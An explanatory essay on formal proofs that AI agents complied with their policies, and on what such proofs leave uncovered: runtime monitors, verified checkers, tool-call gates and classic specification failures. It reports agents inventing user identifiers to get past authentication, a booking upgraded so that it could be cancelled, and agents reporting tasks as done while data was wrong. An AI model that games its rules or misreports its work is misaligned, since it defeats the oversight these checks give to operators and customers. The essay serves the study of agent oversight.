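# When an AI Agent Provably Follows a Flawed Policy: Effects on Blame and Scrutiny

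## What a compliance proof shows and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. For example, when a customer asks an airline to cancel and refund a booking, the model picks one of the airline's tools, such as a booking lookup, fills in the details, calls it, reads the result and picks the next call. The ordered record of these calls is the agent's trace. Some calls move money and are hard to undo, so companies give their agents rules.

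The rules usually start as a policy in ordinary prose. Software cannot reliably check an agent against prose, so engineers rewrite as much of the policy as they can as a specification, a precise statement, often in logic, of what the system must and must not do. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from an airline benchmark, where the rule that a refund must derive from a reservation becomes a logical condition on the trace. For every refund call, there must be a call that looked up the same reservation, and the refund amount must depend on data from that lookup.

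Once the rules have this form, a machine can formally verify an agent as well as test it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. A compliance proof is a proof, or a record of automatic checks, showing that an agent's actions satisfied its formal policy. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts such a check between a model and its tools, using Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the check executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, while agents with it executed none.

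Validation is a different job. It means checking that the specification matches what people need, and no compliance proof does that.

For decades this distinction mattered mainly to specialists, because proofs took too much work for almost everyone else. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recalls that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models have greatly reduced that work, a change that Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, dates to the models of late 2025. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had spent a decade mostly on software testing because formal methods would not scale. Now a model can keep proposing proofs, and nobody has to trust it because a proof checker rejects the bad ones. Donaldson notes that the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

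### Four links

A chain of four links runs from what people want to what an agent does:

what people want → the written policy → the formal rules → the agent's behaviour

A compliance proof covers only the last arrow, and even there it depends on assumptions, for example, that the order database holds the right dates. People handle the two earlier arrows, often with a model's help, and a mistake in either one doesn't invalidate the proof.

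When people turn their wishes into a written policy, they leave out cases they did not foresee or that seemed too obvious to mention. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) observes that a correctly enforced policy can still leave safety gaps, and can also be too strict and block safe calls. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which the standing rules permit a call that the user did not ask for at that moment.

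Translating a written policy into logic also loses some of its meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of the rule "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the context, which formal policy languages cannot express. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules in 583 lines for three kinds of business. The team notes that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made at this stage. The method used by He and colleagues also starts from a model's draft. They then go through the policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. This check relies on careful reading, so its quality depends on the reader.

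Sankar and colleagues roughly measured how often violations get past the formal check by having a second language model judge whether the agents' calls broke the *written* policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of episodes without the check. With the check on, and with the agent told why a call had been refused, it still flagged 6.5%, although every call in those episodes had passed the formal rules. An audit of the 88 flagged episodes found requirements missing from the formal policy, faulty records of customers' consent, and mistakes by the judge. Bad formalisation therefore explains only part of the 6.5%, but the proofs were valid throughout.

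Older figures on machine translation of prose into formal language look much worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark of planning problems on which models reached 96.1% well-formed output, but GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time and the best fine-tuned model's 34.2%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so these rates should not be taken as current. But a translation can still be well-formed and wrong, and a verifier working from a rule mistranslated in this way can find no violation in an unsafe plan.

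### Forty refunds

Suppose a shop's written policy for its refund agent is that the agent may refund any order under 30 days old, up to $500 each. An engineer turns this into a formal rule:

for every refund call *c* in the trace: age(*c*) < 30 days and amount(*c*) ≤ $500

A fraudster places forty orders of $490 over three weeks, keeps the goods and requests a refund for each. The agent looks up each order, finds it recent enough and cheap enough to refund, and pays. The shop loses $19,600 but still has a valid proof that its agent did nothing the formal policy forbade, because every call satisfied the rule.

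The formula explains how this can happen. It applies to one call at a time, with no term for the customer and nothing that adds one refund to another. Forty calls pass forty separate checks and the total never comes up. The missing rule would have been easy to write:

for every customer *u*: the sum of amount(*c*) over all refund calls *c* to *u* in the past 30 days ≤ some cap

Existing tools could also have enforced the rule. LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events, and one of the paper's examples is an account with a spending budget. The only failure was that nobody at the shop wrote the rule down.

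The error could have entered at either of two steps. Perhaps the manager who wrote the policy never thought about repeat claims, so the written policy fell short of what the shop wanted. Or perhaps the manager meant "up to $500 each" as $500 per customer, and the engineer read it as $500 per order. In that case the policy was sound, if loosely worded, and the formalisation was wrong. The proof is identical in both cases, so an investigator has to ask the manager and the engineer which it was.

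### Blame and scrutiny can move separately

A proof like the shop's could have two bad effects that are easy to confuse. One is a blame shift, where people change whom they hold responsible for the harm because someone can show that the agent followed its rules. The other is a loss of scrutiny, where people put less effort into looking for errors in the policy. Where possible, it is better to measure scrutiny by the share of errors people find than by the hours they spend reading, because some of that time can be unproductive.

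A compliance proof can shift blame without reducing scrutiny of the policy, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the shop's reviewers read the policy closely, spotted the missing cap and warned about it, but the manager decided to accept the risk until after the holidays. After the fraud, the company that supplied the agent produces its proof, and the manager gets the blame that would have fallen on the supplier. Or suppose nobody had reread the policy in months because the compliance dashboard was always green. After the fraud, the shop's directors blame the supplier just as they would have without a proof.

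Scrutiny and blame also differ in timing, since scrutiny can prevent a loss and blame mostly follows one. But people who expect to escape blame may scrutinize less carefully.

Shifting blame away from the agent can be justified. If the agent did comply, its supplier can fairly say so, and the person to question is whoever wrote or approved the rule. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay in favour of verified software, counts it as a benefit of formal specifications that an auditor can tell exactly which assumption failed when something breaks. The shift is worrying when "the agent complied" ends the inquiry and nobody examines the rule. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and proved, guards against one form of this by holding that engineers remain accountable for the generated code and must be able to explain it.

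Both effects have precedents. "Code is law" is the view that anything a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that automatically holds and moves assets) permits is therefore allowed, and people who drained such contracts have used it as a defence. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alarm such as during the shop's forty refunds, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have measured it in pilots, among others.

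### Does a proof replace scrutiny or free it?

Many people who work on verification expect compliance proofs to improve scrutiny of the rules. According to their freed-attention hypothesis, a reviewer who has to read thousands of tool calls has little energy left to ask whether the policy makes sense, and a proof removes the need to read them. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the same argument about mathematics. Hardly anyone can audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem itself is short. If a machine checks the proof, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kleppmann likewise expects the difficulty to move from proving to specifying. Some engineers already work this way. In the "verification farm" of *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where AI agents produce verified software, humans review every specification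 but none of the code or proofs.

A proof helps most when the specification is much shorter than the thing it replaces, as it is for a theorem. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program, so the work of being precise moves to the specification without getting smaller. Miranda also concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

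Under the replacement hypothesis, a proof saves the same hours, but people probably won't spend them on the policy. A manager who reads "proved compliant" may sign off and turn to something else, or cut the review budget. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes programmers going from authors of code to supervisors, and in some cases passive consumers, of code that AI writes for them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* predicts that engineers will spend more time on specifications, in line with the freed-attention view. But it also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he accepts all changes and no longer reads them. It concludes that people stop reviewing carefully once the output is good enough most of the time.

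That evidence is about unproved code, however. Applying it to policies assumes that reviewers treat a proof about behaviour as if it were evidence about the rules. This seems plausible for someone who cannot read Lean and sees only a green tick, but less so for specialists. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a specification that did not match its published standard caused a defect in an encoder for FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme. Across the project, standard tests, trials against other software and human review of the specifications caught what the proofs had missed. This supports the freed-attention hypothesis, but the people involved chose this way of working and knew what their proofs left out. Both hypotheses could be right about different reviewers.

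The amount of discussion among reviewers can't show whether an automated check has replaced their scrutiny or whether they have stopped arguing over trivia and now discuss fewer, better things. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) studied software projects that adopted bots to help review proposed changes, and found that people discussed the changes less afterwards. Developers said this was likely because the bots made things more visible or because the focus of discussion had changed.

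In the closest existing experiment, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. Each group read about a different adviser: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI with a certificate from an inspection agency, an AI with a formal proof that it worked correctly, or a human. Trust in the three AI versions barely differed (3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale). The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two AI groups, but the overall difference in sums invested was not statistically significant. People felt they understood the adviser better with the proof (3.30) than with no assurance (2.95), even though the study explained formal verification only briefly. This fits the replacement hypothesis, which would need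 people to feel informed without having learned much. However, participants had no policy to check and no real money to lose, and the researchers did not ask whom they blamed when the investment failed.

A better test would give two groups of reviewers the refund policy with several planted faults, including the missing cap per customer, and a long trace of the agent's calls. One group would also get a proof that every call complied, while the other would have to check the calls itself. If the group with the proof found fewer of the policy's faults, that would favour replacement; if it found more, that would favour freed attention. The group without the proof must have the calls to check, because otherwise the proof could not free any attention and the design would be biased towards replacement. Reviewers should also decide for themselves when to stop, because the replacement hypothesis most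 plainly predicts that those with the proof will stop early, which a fixed hour would prevent.

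## Reading a proof that an agent followed its policy

A compliance proof is easier to read if you know how engineers make one. In Soteria, He and colleagues go through all the steps: they translate the written rules into logic, describe each tool in a contract, check the agent's plan before it does anything, and check each call again just before it runs. Each step relies on some unverified assumption.

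### From a written rule to a formula

The shop's rule was that its agent may refund any order under 30 days old, up to $500. In Soteria's style of notation, and with the airline benchmark's extra requirement that the amount come from a lookup, it could look like this:

∀ c : Refund. ∃ c′ : Get-Order.
c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.order = c.order ∧ c.day − c′.r.day < 30 ∧ c′.r ⇝ c.amount ∧ c.amount ≤ 500

- ∀ c : Refund means "for every call c to the refund tool in the trace".
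- ∃ c′ : Get-Order means "there is at least one call c′ to the tool that looks up orders".
- c′ ≺ c means that the lookup came before the refund.
- c.order, c.amount and c.day are the order number, amount and date of the refund call, and c′.order is the order number that the agent looked up.
- c′.r is the result that the lookup returned, and c′.r.day is the order date in that result.
- ⇝ means "flows into": the refund amount depends on data from the lookup.
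- ∧ means "and".

A machine can check this on any finished trace by searching for a matching lookup for each refund call.

The formula is more permissive than it looks. "Flows into" is weaker than "equals", so an agent could double a $200 order cost into a $400 refund and still meet every condition. The formula also constrains only refund calls, so a trace without any satisfies it, even if the agent turns away every customer.

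### Contracts and plans

The formula doesn't describe what the tools do, so each tool also has a contract. The contract's precondition limits what the agent may pass to the tool, and its postcondition describes what the tool returns. For example, a payment tool's precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number.

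The proof then treats the postcondition as a fact. Suppose the shop's lookup tool returns the date of an order's last edit instead of the date of purchase. If a customer changed the delivery address on a year-old order yesterday, the order looks one day old, and the proof still succeeds.

Next the agent writes a plan, which is a flowchart in a small programming language. The arrows are tool calls, with conditions for taking them. In He and colleagues' example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent must first confirm that the customer has not flown any part of it, and may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent's plan looks up the booking, works out its age and cancels if it is recent enough, but never checks whether the customer has flown any of the flights.

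Dafny, a program verifier, finds this mistake without running the plan. It follows every path through the flowchart and lists the calls each path would make. At the end of each path, it uses these lists to test the rule that every cancellation must have an earlier flown-flight check for the same reservation. On one path, the list of cancellations has an entry but the list of checks is empty, so Dafny rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it. Dafny also confirms that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan cannot get stuck halfway.

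With a library of ready-made plans for standard procedures, Soteria ended up with a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without the library. If eight retries don't produce a fully verified plan, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its agent uses formally verified planning, even if a run that caused harm had no fully verified plan.

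### Blocking calls at run time

A verified plan doesn't bind the agent either. The agent is still a language model and may deviate from the plan, so Soteria adds runtime enforcement through a monitor between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace so far and evaluates the formulas on the extended trace. If a formula fails, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. If the call is allowed, the monitor then compares the tool's output with the postcondition and stops the run if they don't match, because a wrong contract undermines everything that relied on it.

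Some rules don't fit this scheme. For example, one benchmark requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. An agent breaks this rule by stopping before it reads the file back, so no single call violates it. Soteria checks for such omissions in the plan and again at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations of the specifications. The best competing method kept 93% of tasks free of violations on its best benchmark. Most of the improvement came from the monitor. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with an unverified plan committed 13 violations, and verifying the plans reduced this only to 10. There were 12 violations after adding the library of ready-made plans, and none after adding the monitor.

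The count of zero violations is also less surprising than it sounds, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks a formula and the team counted violations with the same formulas. The result shows only that the enforcement worked. The team had to correct some wrong formulas and add missing ones while auditing the results.

One of the airline tasks shows how much can depend on the wording. Without Soteria, an agent upgraded a customer's booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround the policy does not permit, and note that the agent also skipped the flown-flight check, which the monitor would have caught. But their formula for eligible cancellations only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class, regardless of when the customer got it. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, ran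 the flown-flight check and then cancelled would satisfy the formula.

### Checkers that come with their own proof

Soteria's monitor is itself a program and might have bugs. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) address part of that problem by proving the checkers correct. For each rule, a language model writes a definition, a short program and a proof in Lean. For example, the definition might say that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The program then tests a proposed refund, and the proof must show that the program answers "true" exactly when the definition holds. If Lean rejects the proof, the model has to try again.

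People then only need to compare the definition with the written policy, and don't need to read the checking program. This procedure applies the freed-attention hypothesis, although nobody measured how carefully people read the definitions.

The proof covers the program but not the values that go into it. Interwhen reads the tool's name and arguments directly from the call, and a small language model extracts other facts from the customer's messages. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 values from messages. In maze puzzles, where the values come from a model's free-form reasoning, about 12,000 extractions produced 5 wrong values and 15 missing ones. When a value is missing, the checker returns "unknown" and the agent continues. The paper defines a trace as compliant as long as no rule comes out false, so a trace with an "unknown" result can still count as compliant.

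On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the fairly small open model Qwen3-30B initially scored 32%. Checkers made from the written policy raised that to 42%. The team then examined the model's runs on ten training tasks and found that the policy was incomplete. For example, it allowed a data top-up of "at most 2GB" where the benchmark required exactly 2GB. Amending the policy and regenerating the checkers raised the score to 71%, and adding checks drawn from each customer's request raised it to 88%. These figures are for Python checkers that people had validated by hand. The full set with Lean proofs scored 84%.

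Enforcing the policy as written gained 10 points, and fixing the policy gained another 29. If the team had stopped at a valid proof for the original policy, it would have missed the larger gain. It found the missing rules by reading what the agent had done.

### Gates on tool calls

Many companies will settle for a simpler check called a deterministic gate, a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the current database and returns "allow" or "reject". It uses no language model and always returns the same answer for the same call and database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench.

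The paper first examines how agents fail without gates. The benchmark's tools are permissive. The cancellation tool, for example, will cancel any existing reservation, whether or not the policy allows it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The agent may then tell the customer that the request was handled correctly, and a manager who skims the transcripts would see a polite conversation and what looks like a finished task.

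The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent got right five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also gained about 10 points, though that comparison was run only once. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate got it right in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. The gate made the difference because it checks the database rather than the customer's claims.

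No proof connects these gates to the policy. The team audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. The other 40 times, it blocked a change that the agent should have made. Both gates ran exactly as programmed, so a log of checks passed and calls blocked would look equally good for either. The gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead.

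### When the facts themselves are uncertain

Some rules depend on facts that no database records, such as whether a file is confidential, and a classifier can only estimate them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an upper limit on the probability that a call breaks the rule. The monitor blocks the call if that limit is too high.

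In the paper's worked example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and emails the result to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks sensitive data if A contains some and the redaction fails, or if B contains some.

If these events are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Combining it with B gives 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

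But they may not be independent. If the redaction tool fails precisely on the kind of data that A contains, the first route can be as likely as the redaction failure, which is 0.1. In the worst case, the first route also never occurs when B is sensitive, so the probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that uses this worst-case figure and blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email, whereas a monitor that assumed independence would let it through.

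The time needed to find the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound that is quicker to find. It is sometimes a little too high, but they prove that it is never too low. In tests on agents' recorded actions, their method flagged every case whose worst-case risk exceeded the threshold. A sampling method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of such cases on one set of shell commands. However, the team generated the probabilities at random, so these tests check the arithmetic and don't measure real leaks.

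The guarantee is only as reliable as the numbers it is based on. Someone must measure the redaction tool's failure rate on representative files, and the method assumes that attackers can't make the tool fail more often. On long tasks, the worst-case limit on risk can approach 100% even when each step carries little risk. The monitor would then block harmless calls or keep asking a person for approval, and the team warns that people tire of such requests.

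The four designs differ in what they promise and in what they do when a check breaks down:

| Design | What it guarantees | What people must get right | When a check cannot finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | No executed call breaks the formulas | The formulas and the tool contracts | Runs a partly verified plan, with the monitor still on; stops if a tool breaks its contract |
| interwhen | Each Lean checker matches its formal rule | The formal rules and the extraction of facts | Lets the agent carry on if a fact is missing |
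| Deterministic gates | Calls that a gate rejects do not run | The gate's code | Allows the call if the gate crashes |
| Probabilistic verification | Risk stays below a set threshold | The input probabilities and the model of each tool | May use a looser limit, which blocks more |

### The verifier tax

Blocking an agent's call can leave a customer's request, such as a refund, unresolved. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents finish the job after a blocked call, using airline and retail tasks and two small open models. Their enforcement stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The checks also made conversations longer and more expensive.

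The measure behind that 5% is the safe success rate, which Dantas and colleagues define as:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) ÷ (all tasks)

Blocking a forbidden call prevents a violation but doesn't complete the task, so it can leave this rate unchanged. Agents may also find another forbidden way to reach the same result. Sah and colleagues found that agents often invented user identifiers to get past the requirement to authenticate the customer, and those tasks counted as unsafe successes.

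Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest rating for certainty because it rests on a single study that nobody had replicated. Later results suggest that enforcement's effect on task success depends on what the agent can do after a block. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, enforcement raised the success rate overall, but in one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. Soteria lets a blocked agent fall back on its plan. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

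Even so, airline tasks run on GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents each with Soteria, four times as much as with no enforcement. On a set of harder office and file-management tasks, the same model with Soteria had no violations but completed only 11.6% of the tasks.

Checking an agent's actions can make it less helpful, especially when the rules are vague. On a safety benchmark with loosely worded rules, the fullest version of interwhen raised the safety score from 49% to 72%, but the agent's helpfulness on tasks it could have done safely fell from 98% to 89%. Bhat and colleagues attribute this drop to overly cautious checkers.

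Many of the models in these studies are already out of date, and stronger models will change the success rates. Even then, an agent can have zero violations either because it did its work well or because it did very little, so anyone who receives a violation count should also ask for the safe success rate.

### Proofs and signed records

Suppliers may also offer a signed log of the checks that ran. The digital signature is useful because it lets anyone confirm that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since. If the log reads "refund rule: passed", the signature shows who vouched for that statement, but not that the check was correct or even that it took place.

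Stronger cryptographic methods can prove that a particular program produced a particular output from particular inputs, without the reader having to rerun it. Some can do so without revealing the inputs. Such a proof would settle whether the check ran, but the program could still be as flawed as the baggage gate, which was right no more than twice in 42 runs.

A proof that a rule held has a different advantage, which is that the recipient can check it again. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, built a prototype that applies this to code written by a language model. The user picks a safety property, such as a ban on file paths containing "..", which attackers use to break out of a permitted folder. The model must deliver its code with a proof that the code has this property, and the user's own computer checks the proof. If the provider tampers with the code so that the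 proof no longer fits, the check fails. The user still has to trust the checker and the step that turns the chosen property into formal conditions, which the team did by hand in the prototype.

An auditor could treat an agent in the same way. With the full trace, the formulas and the checker, the auditor can rerun the checks and ignore the supplier's dashboard. Rerunning them cannot establish whether the trace is a faithful record of what the agent did, so the supplier could still prove compliance for a run that never happened. A signature helps guard against this.

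The trace also has to be complete. Before scoring, Reddy and colleagues removed rejected calls from the recorded history, because the benchmark would otherwise have replayed them in a copy of the database without gates. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an investigator would want to see those calls, since an agent that tried thirty forbidden refunds before finding one that passed behaved very differently from an agent whose first attempt passed.

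### What to ask about any compliance proof

The same five questions apply whether the document is a Lean proof or a log from a gate.

- Whose policy is it? Someone approved the written rules, and someone approved the formal ones. These may be different people, and the second may be an engineer whom nobody authorised to decide what counts as a valid refund. With interwhen, the researchers themselves added rules that the written policy lacked.

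- Which version? Teams correct their formulas as they go, as the makers of Soteria did. A proof about today's rules is no evidence about a refund in March, so the investigator needs the version that was in force at the time and a list of later changes.

- Which tools does it cover? Soteria's monitor skips any formula that does not mention the tool in question. If the shop adds a tool that issues store credit, the refund rule won't apply to it until someone extends the rule. Calls that reach a tool without passing through the monitor escape the rules altogether.

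- What does it assume? The usual assumptions are that the tools honour their contracts and the database is correct. Probabilistic verification adds measured failure rates and attackers who can't change them. It is worth asking who last tested each assumption, and on what data.

- Which components does it trust without proof? The line between the proved and the trusted parts is the verification boundary. Soteria trusts Dafny and the code of its own monitor. Interwhen trusts Lean and whatever extracts the facts. With hand-written gates nothing is proved, so the reader has to trust all of the code, including the part that decides what happens when a gate crashes.

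## Recognising how a specification can be wrong

The forty refunds went through because the shop had no rule about totals, but a loss can happen despite a valid proof for other reasons too. The shop might have put the wrong number in a rule. Its rules might be good but its beliefs about its own systems false, as with the lookup tool that returned the date of an order's last edit. Or the supplier might have proved only part of the software correct, while the shop thought the proof covered all of it.

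The four faults are a wrong rule, a missing property, a false assumption about the surroundings, and an unproved part that people mistakenly believe was proved. AI agents are too new to have much of a record, so most of the cases come from aircraft, networks and cryptography.

### A wrong rule: the landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 came in to land at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind and flew a little fast to allow for gusts, but by touchdown the wind was mostly behind them.

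An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that kill the lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reverse thrust and spoilers can be deadly in the air, so the software allowed them only after landing. It had no direct way to tell that the plane had landed, so the designers gave it a substitute:

reverse thrust: load on left main gear ≥ 6.3 tonnes and load on right main gear ≥ 6.3 tonnes

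spoilers: the same condition, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots

The pilots had banked the plane into the crosswind they expected, so the right gear touched down about nine seconds before the left. During those seconds the wheels slid on the wet surface instead of spinning up, so neither condition held. The plane ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

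The braking software did what its specification required. Nobody had formally proved this, but a proof would have succeeded because the fault was in the specified rule. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions for the crash and treated the braking logic as a contributing factor.

Rules for agents also rely on substitutes. The shop cares whether a refund claim is honest. Its database doesn't record that, but it does record dates, so the rule checks the order's age.

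### A missing property: Wi-Fi and the airline agent

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. The phone installs the key after the third message and confirms with the fourth. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, and must never reuse a counter value with the same key.

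In 2005 a Stanford team that included John Mitchell proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In 2017 *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven, showed how to break WPA2 without contradicting either theorem.

Their attacker sits between the two devices and blocks the fourth message. The access point hears nothing and repeats the third message, as the standard tells it to. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter, so the next packets reuse old counter values. The encryption combines each plaintext *p* with a stream of bits *k* that depends only on the key and the counter:

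c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The attacker records both encrypted packets and combines them, which cancels *k*. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet, which is often easy because much network traffic is predictable, they can work out the contents of the other.

The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone in the handshake, so both theorems are still true. The model behind the proof did not represent key installation, so it could not include the crucial rule that the phone installs each key at most once.

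An agent's rules can have a similar gap. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an odd failure by its model Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids changing the flights on such tickets, so the benchmark expected a refusal. But the policy also lets customers pay for a better cabin, and it allows flight changes in the better cabins. Claude upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. The policy allowed each step, and no rule covered the two together.

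The benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate, but granted that such a detour could count as gaming the rules in other settings. He et al. took the stricter view of a similar trick in their Soteria tests, where an agent upgraded a booking to make it cancellable. The trace doesn't show which view is right. The airline might be glad to sell the upgrade, or it might keep basic economy rigid so that people pay more for flexibility when they book. Until someone at the airline says which is true, it isn't clear that the policy has a fault.

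### A false assumption: the honest partner

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Leaving out the steps that fetch the keys, the protocol has three messages, which use random numbers called nonces:

1. Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted for Bob.
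2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce with a nonce of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read the first message, so whoever returns Alice's nonce must be Bob. Likewise, whoever returns Bob's nonce must be Alice. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham turned this argument into a formal proof around 1989, using a logic they had designed for such protocols.

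In 1995 Gavin Lowe found the hole. As Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, explains, he modelled the protocol for FDR, a program that searches through possible sequences of events for one that breaks a specification. He also let the intruder be an ordinary member of the network, with whom others might choose to talk. Call her Mallory. The attack starts when Alice contacts her in good faith:

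1. Alice sends Mallory her nonce and name, encrypted for Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob and sends them to him as if from Alice.
3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this, so she simply passes it on.
4. Alice sees the nonce she was expecting, takes the reply for Mallory's and returns the other nonce, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory now has Bob's nonce and sends it to him. Bob believes he is talking to Alice.

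Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice would then see "Bob" where she expected "Mallory" and stop.

The older proof's reasoning was valid. Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, traces the failure to an assumption in its logic that participants do not divulge secrets. In the attack, Alice gives Bob's nonce to Mallory while following the protocol exactly. Needham recalled in a 1999 *Keynote Address* that he and Schroeder had openly assumed that participants would behave as they were supposed to. That assumption was reasonable for a network of colleagues in 1978 but much less so on the public internet.

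It is therefore debatable whether Lowe broke the protocol or used it in a setting it was never meant for. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson counts this attack among many that involve disagreement about working assumptions. Anderson and Bond make a similar point about the related shared-key protocol, whose inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. For someone who relies on the proof, the result is the same either way, because Mallory got in even though the theorem held.

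Lowe assumed in his analysis that a participant can tell a name from a nonce. Meadows dropped that assumption and found a different attack on the original protocol, in which Alice mistakes Bob's nonce for someone's name and sends it to the key server unencrypted.

False assumptions also occur where proved software connects to ordinary software. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. None was in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice, but the connecting code used an internet protocol that sometimes does.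 One of the tools could report a successful verification when the prover had crashed.

An agent's monitor has the same kind of boundary. The database, the tools and the customer are all outside it, and the customer may be a malicious attacker.

### An unproved part taken for a proved one: libcrux

Libcrux is an open-source cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and some of its code is formally verified. Newer texts name CE Labs as the developer because Cryspen spun off its cryptographic engineering in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). The messaging app Signal depends on Libcrux's sister library, hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key.

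*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that the proofs missed in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in the verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified.

#### Nine bugs outside the proofs

One of the nine, a mix-up over byte order, caused decryption failures in Signal. In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda discovered another when he noticed that the same starting data produced different keys on two kinds of computer. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) explains that on chips lacking a certain instruction, an unverified fallback passed the wrong arguments, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

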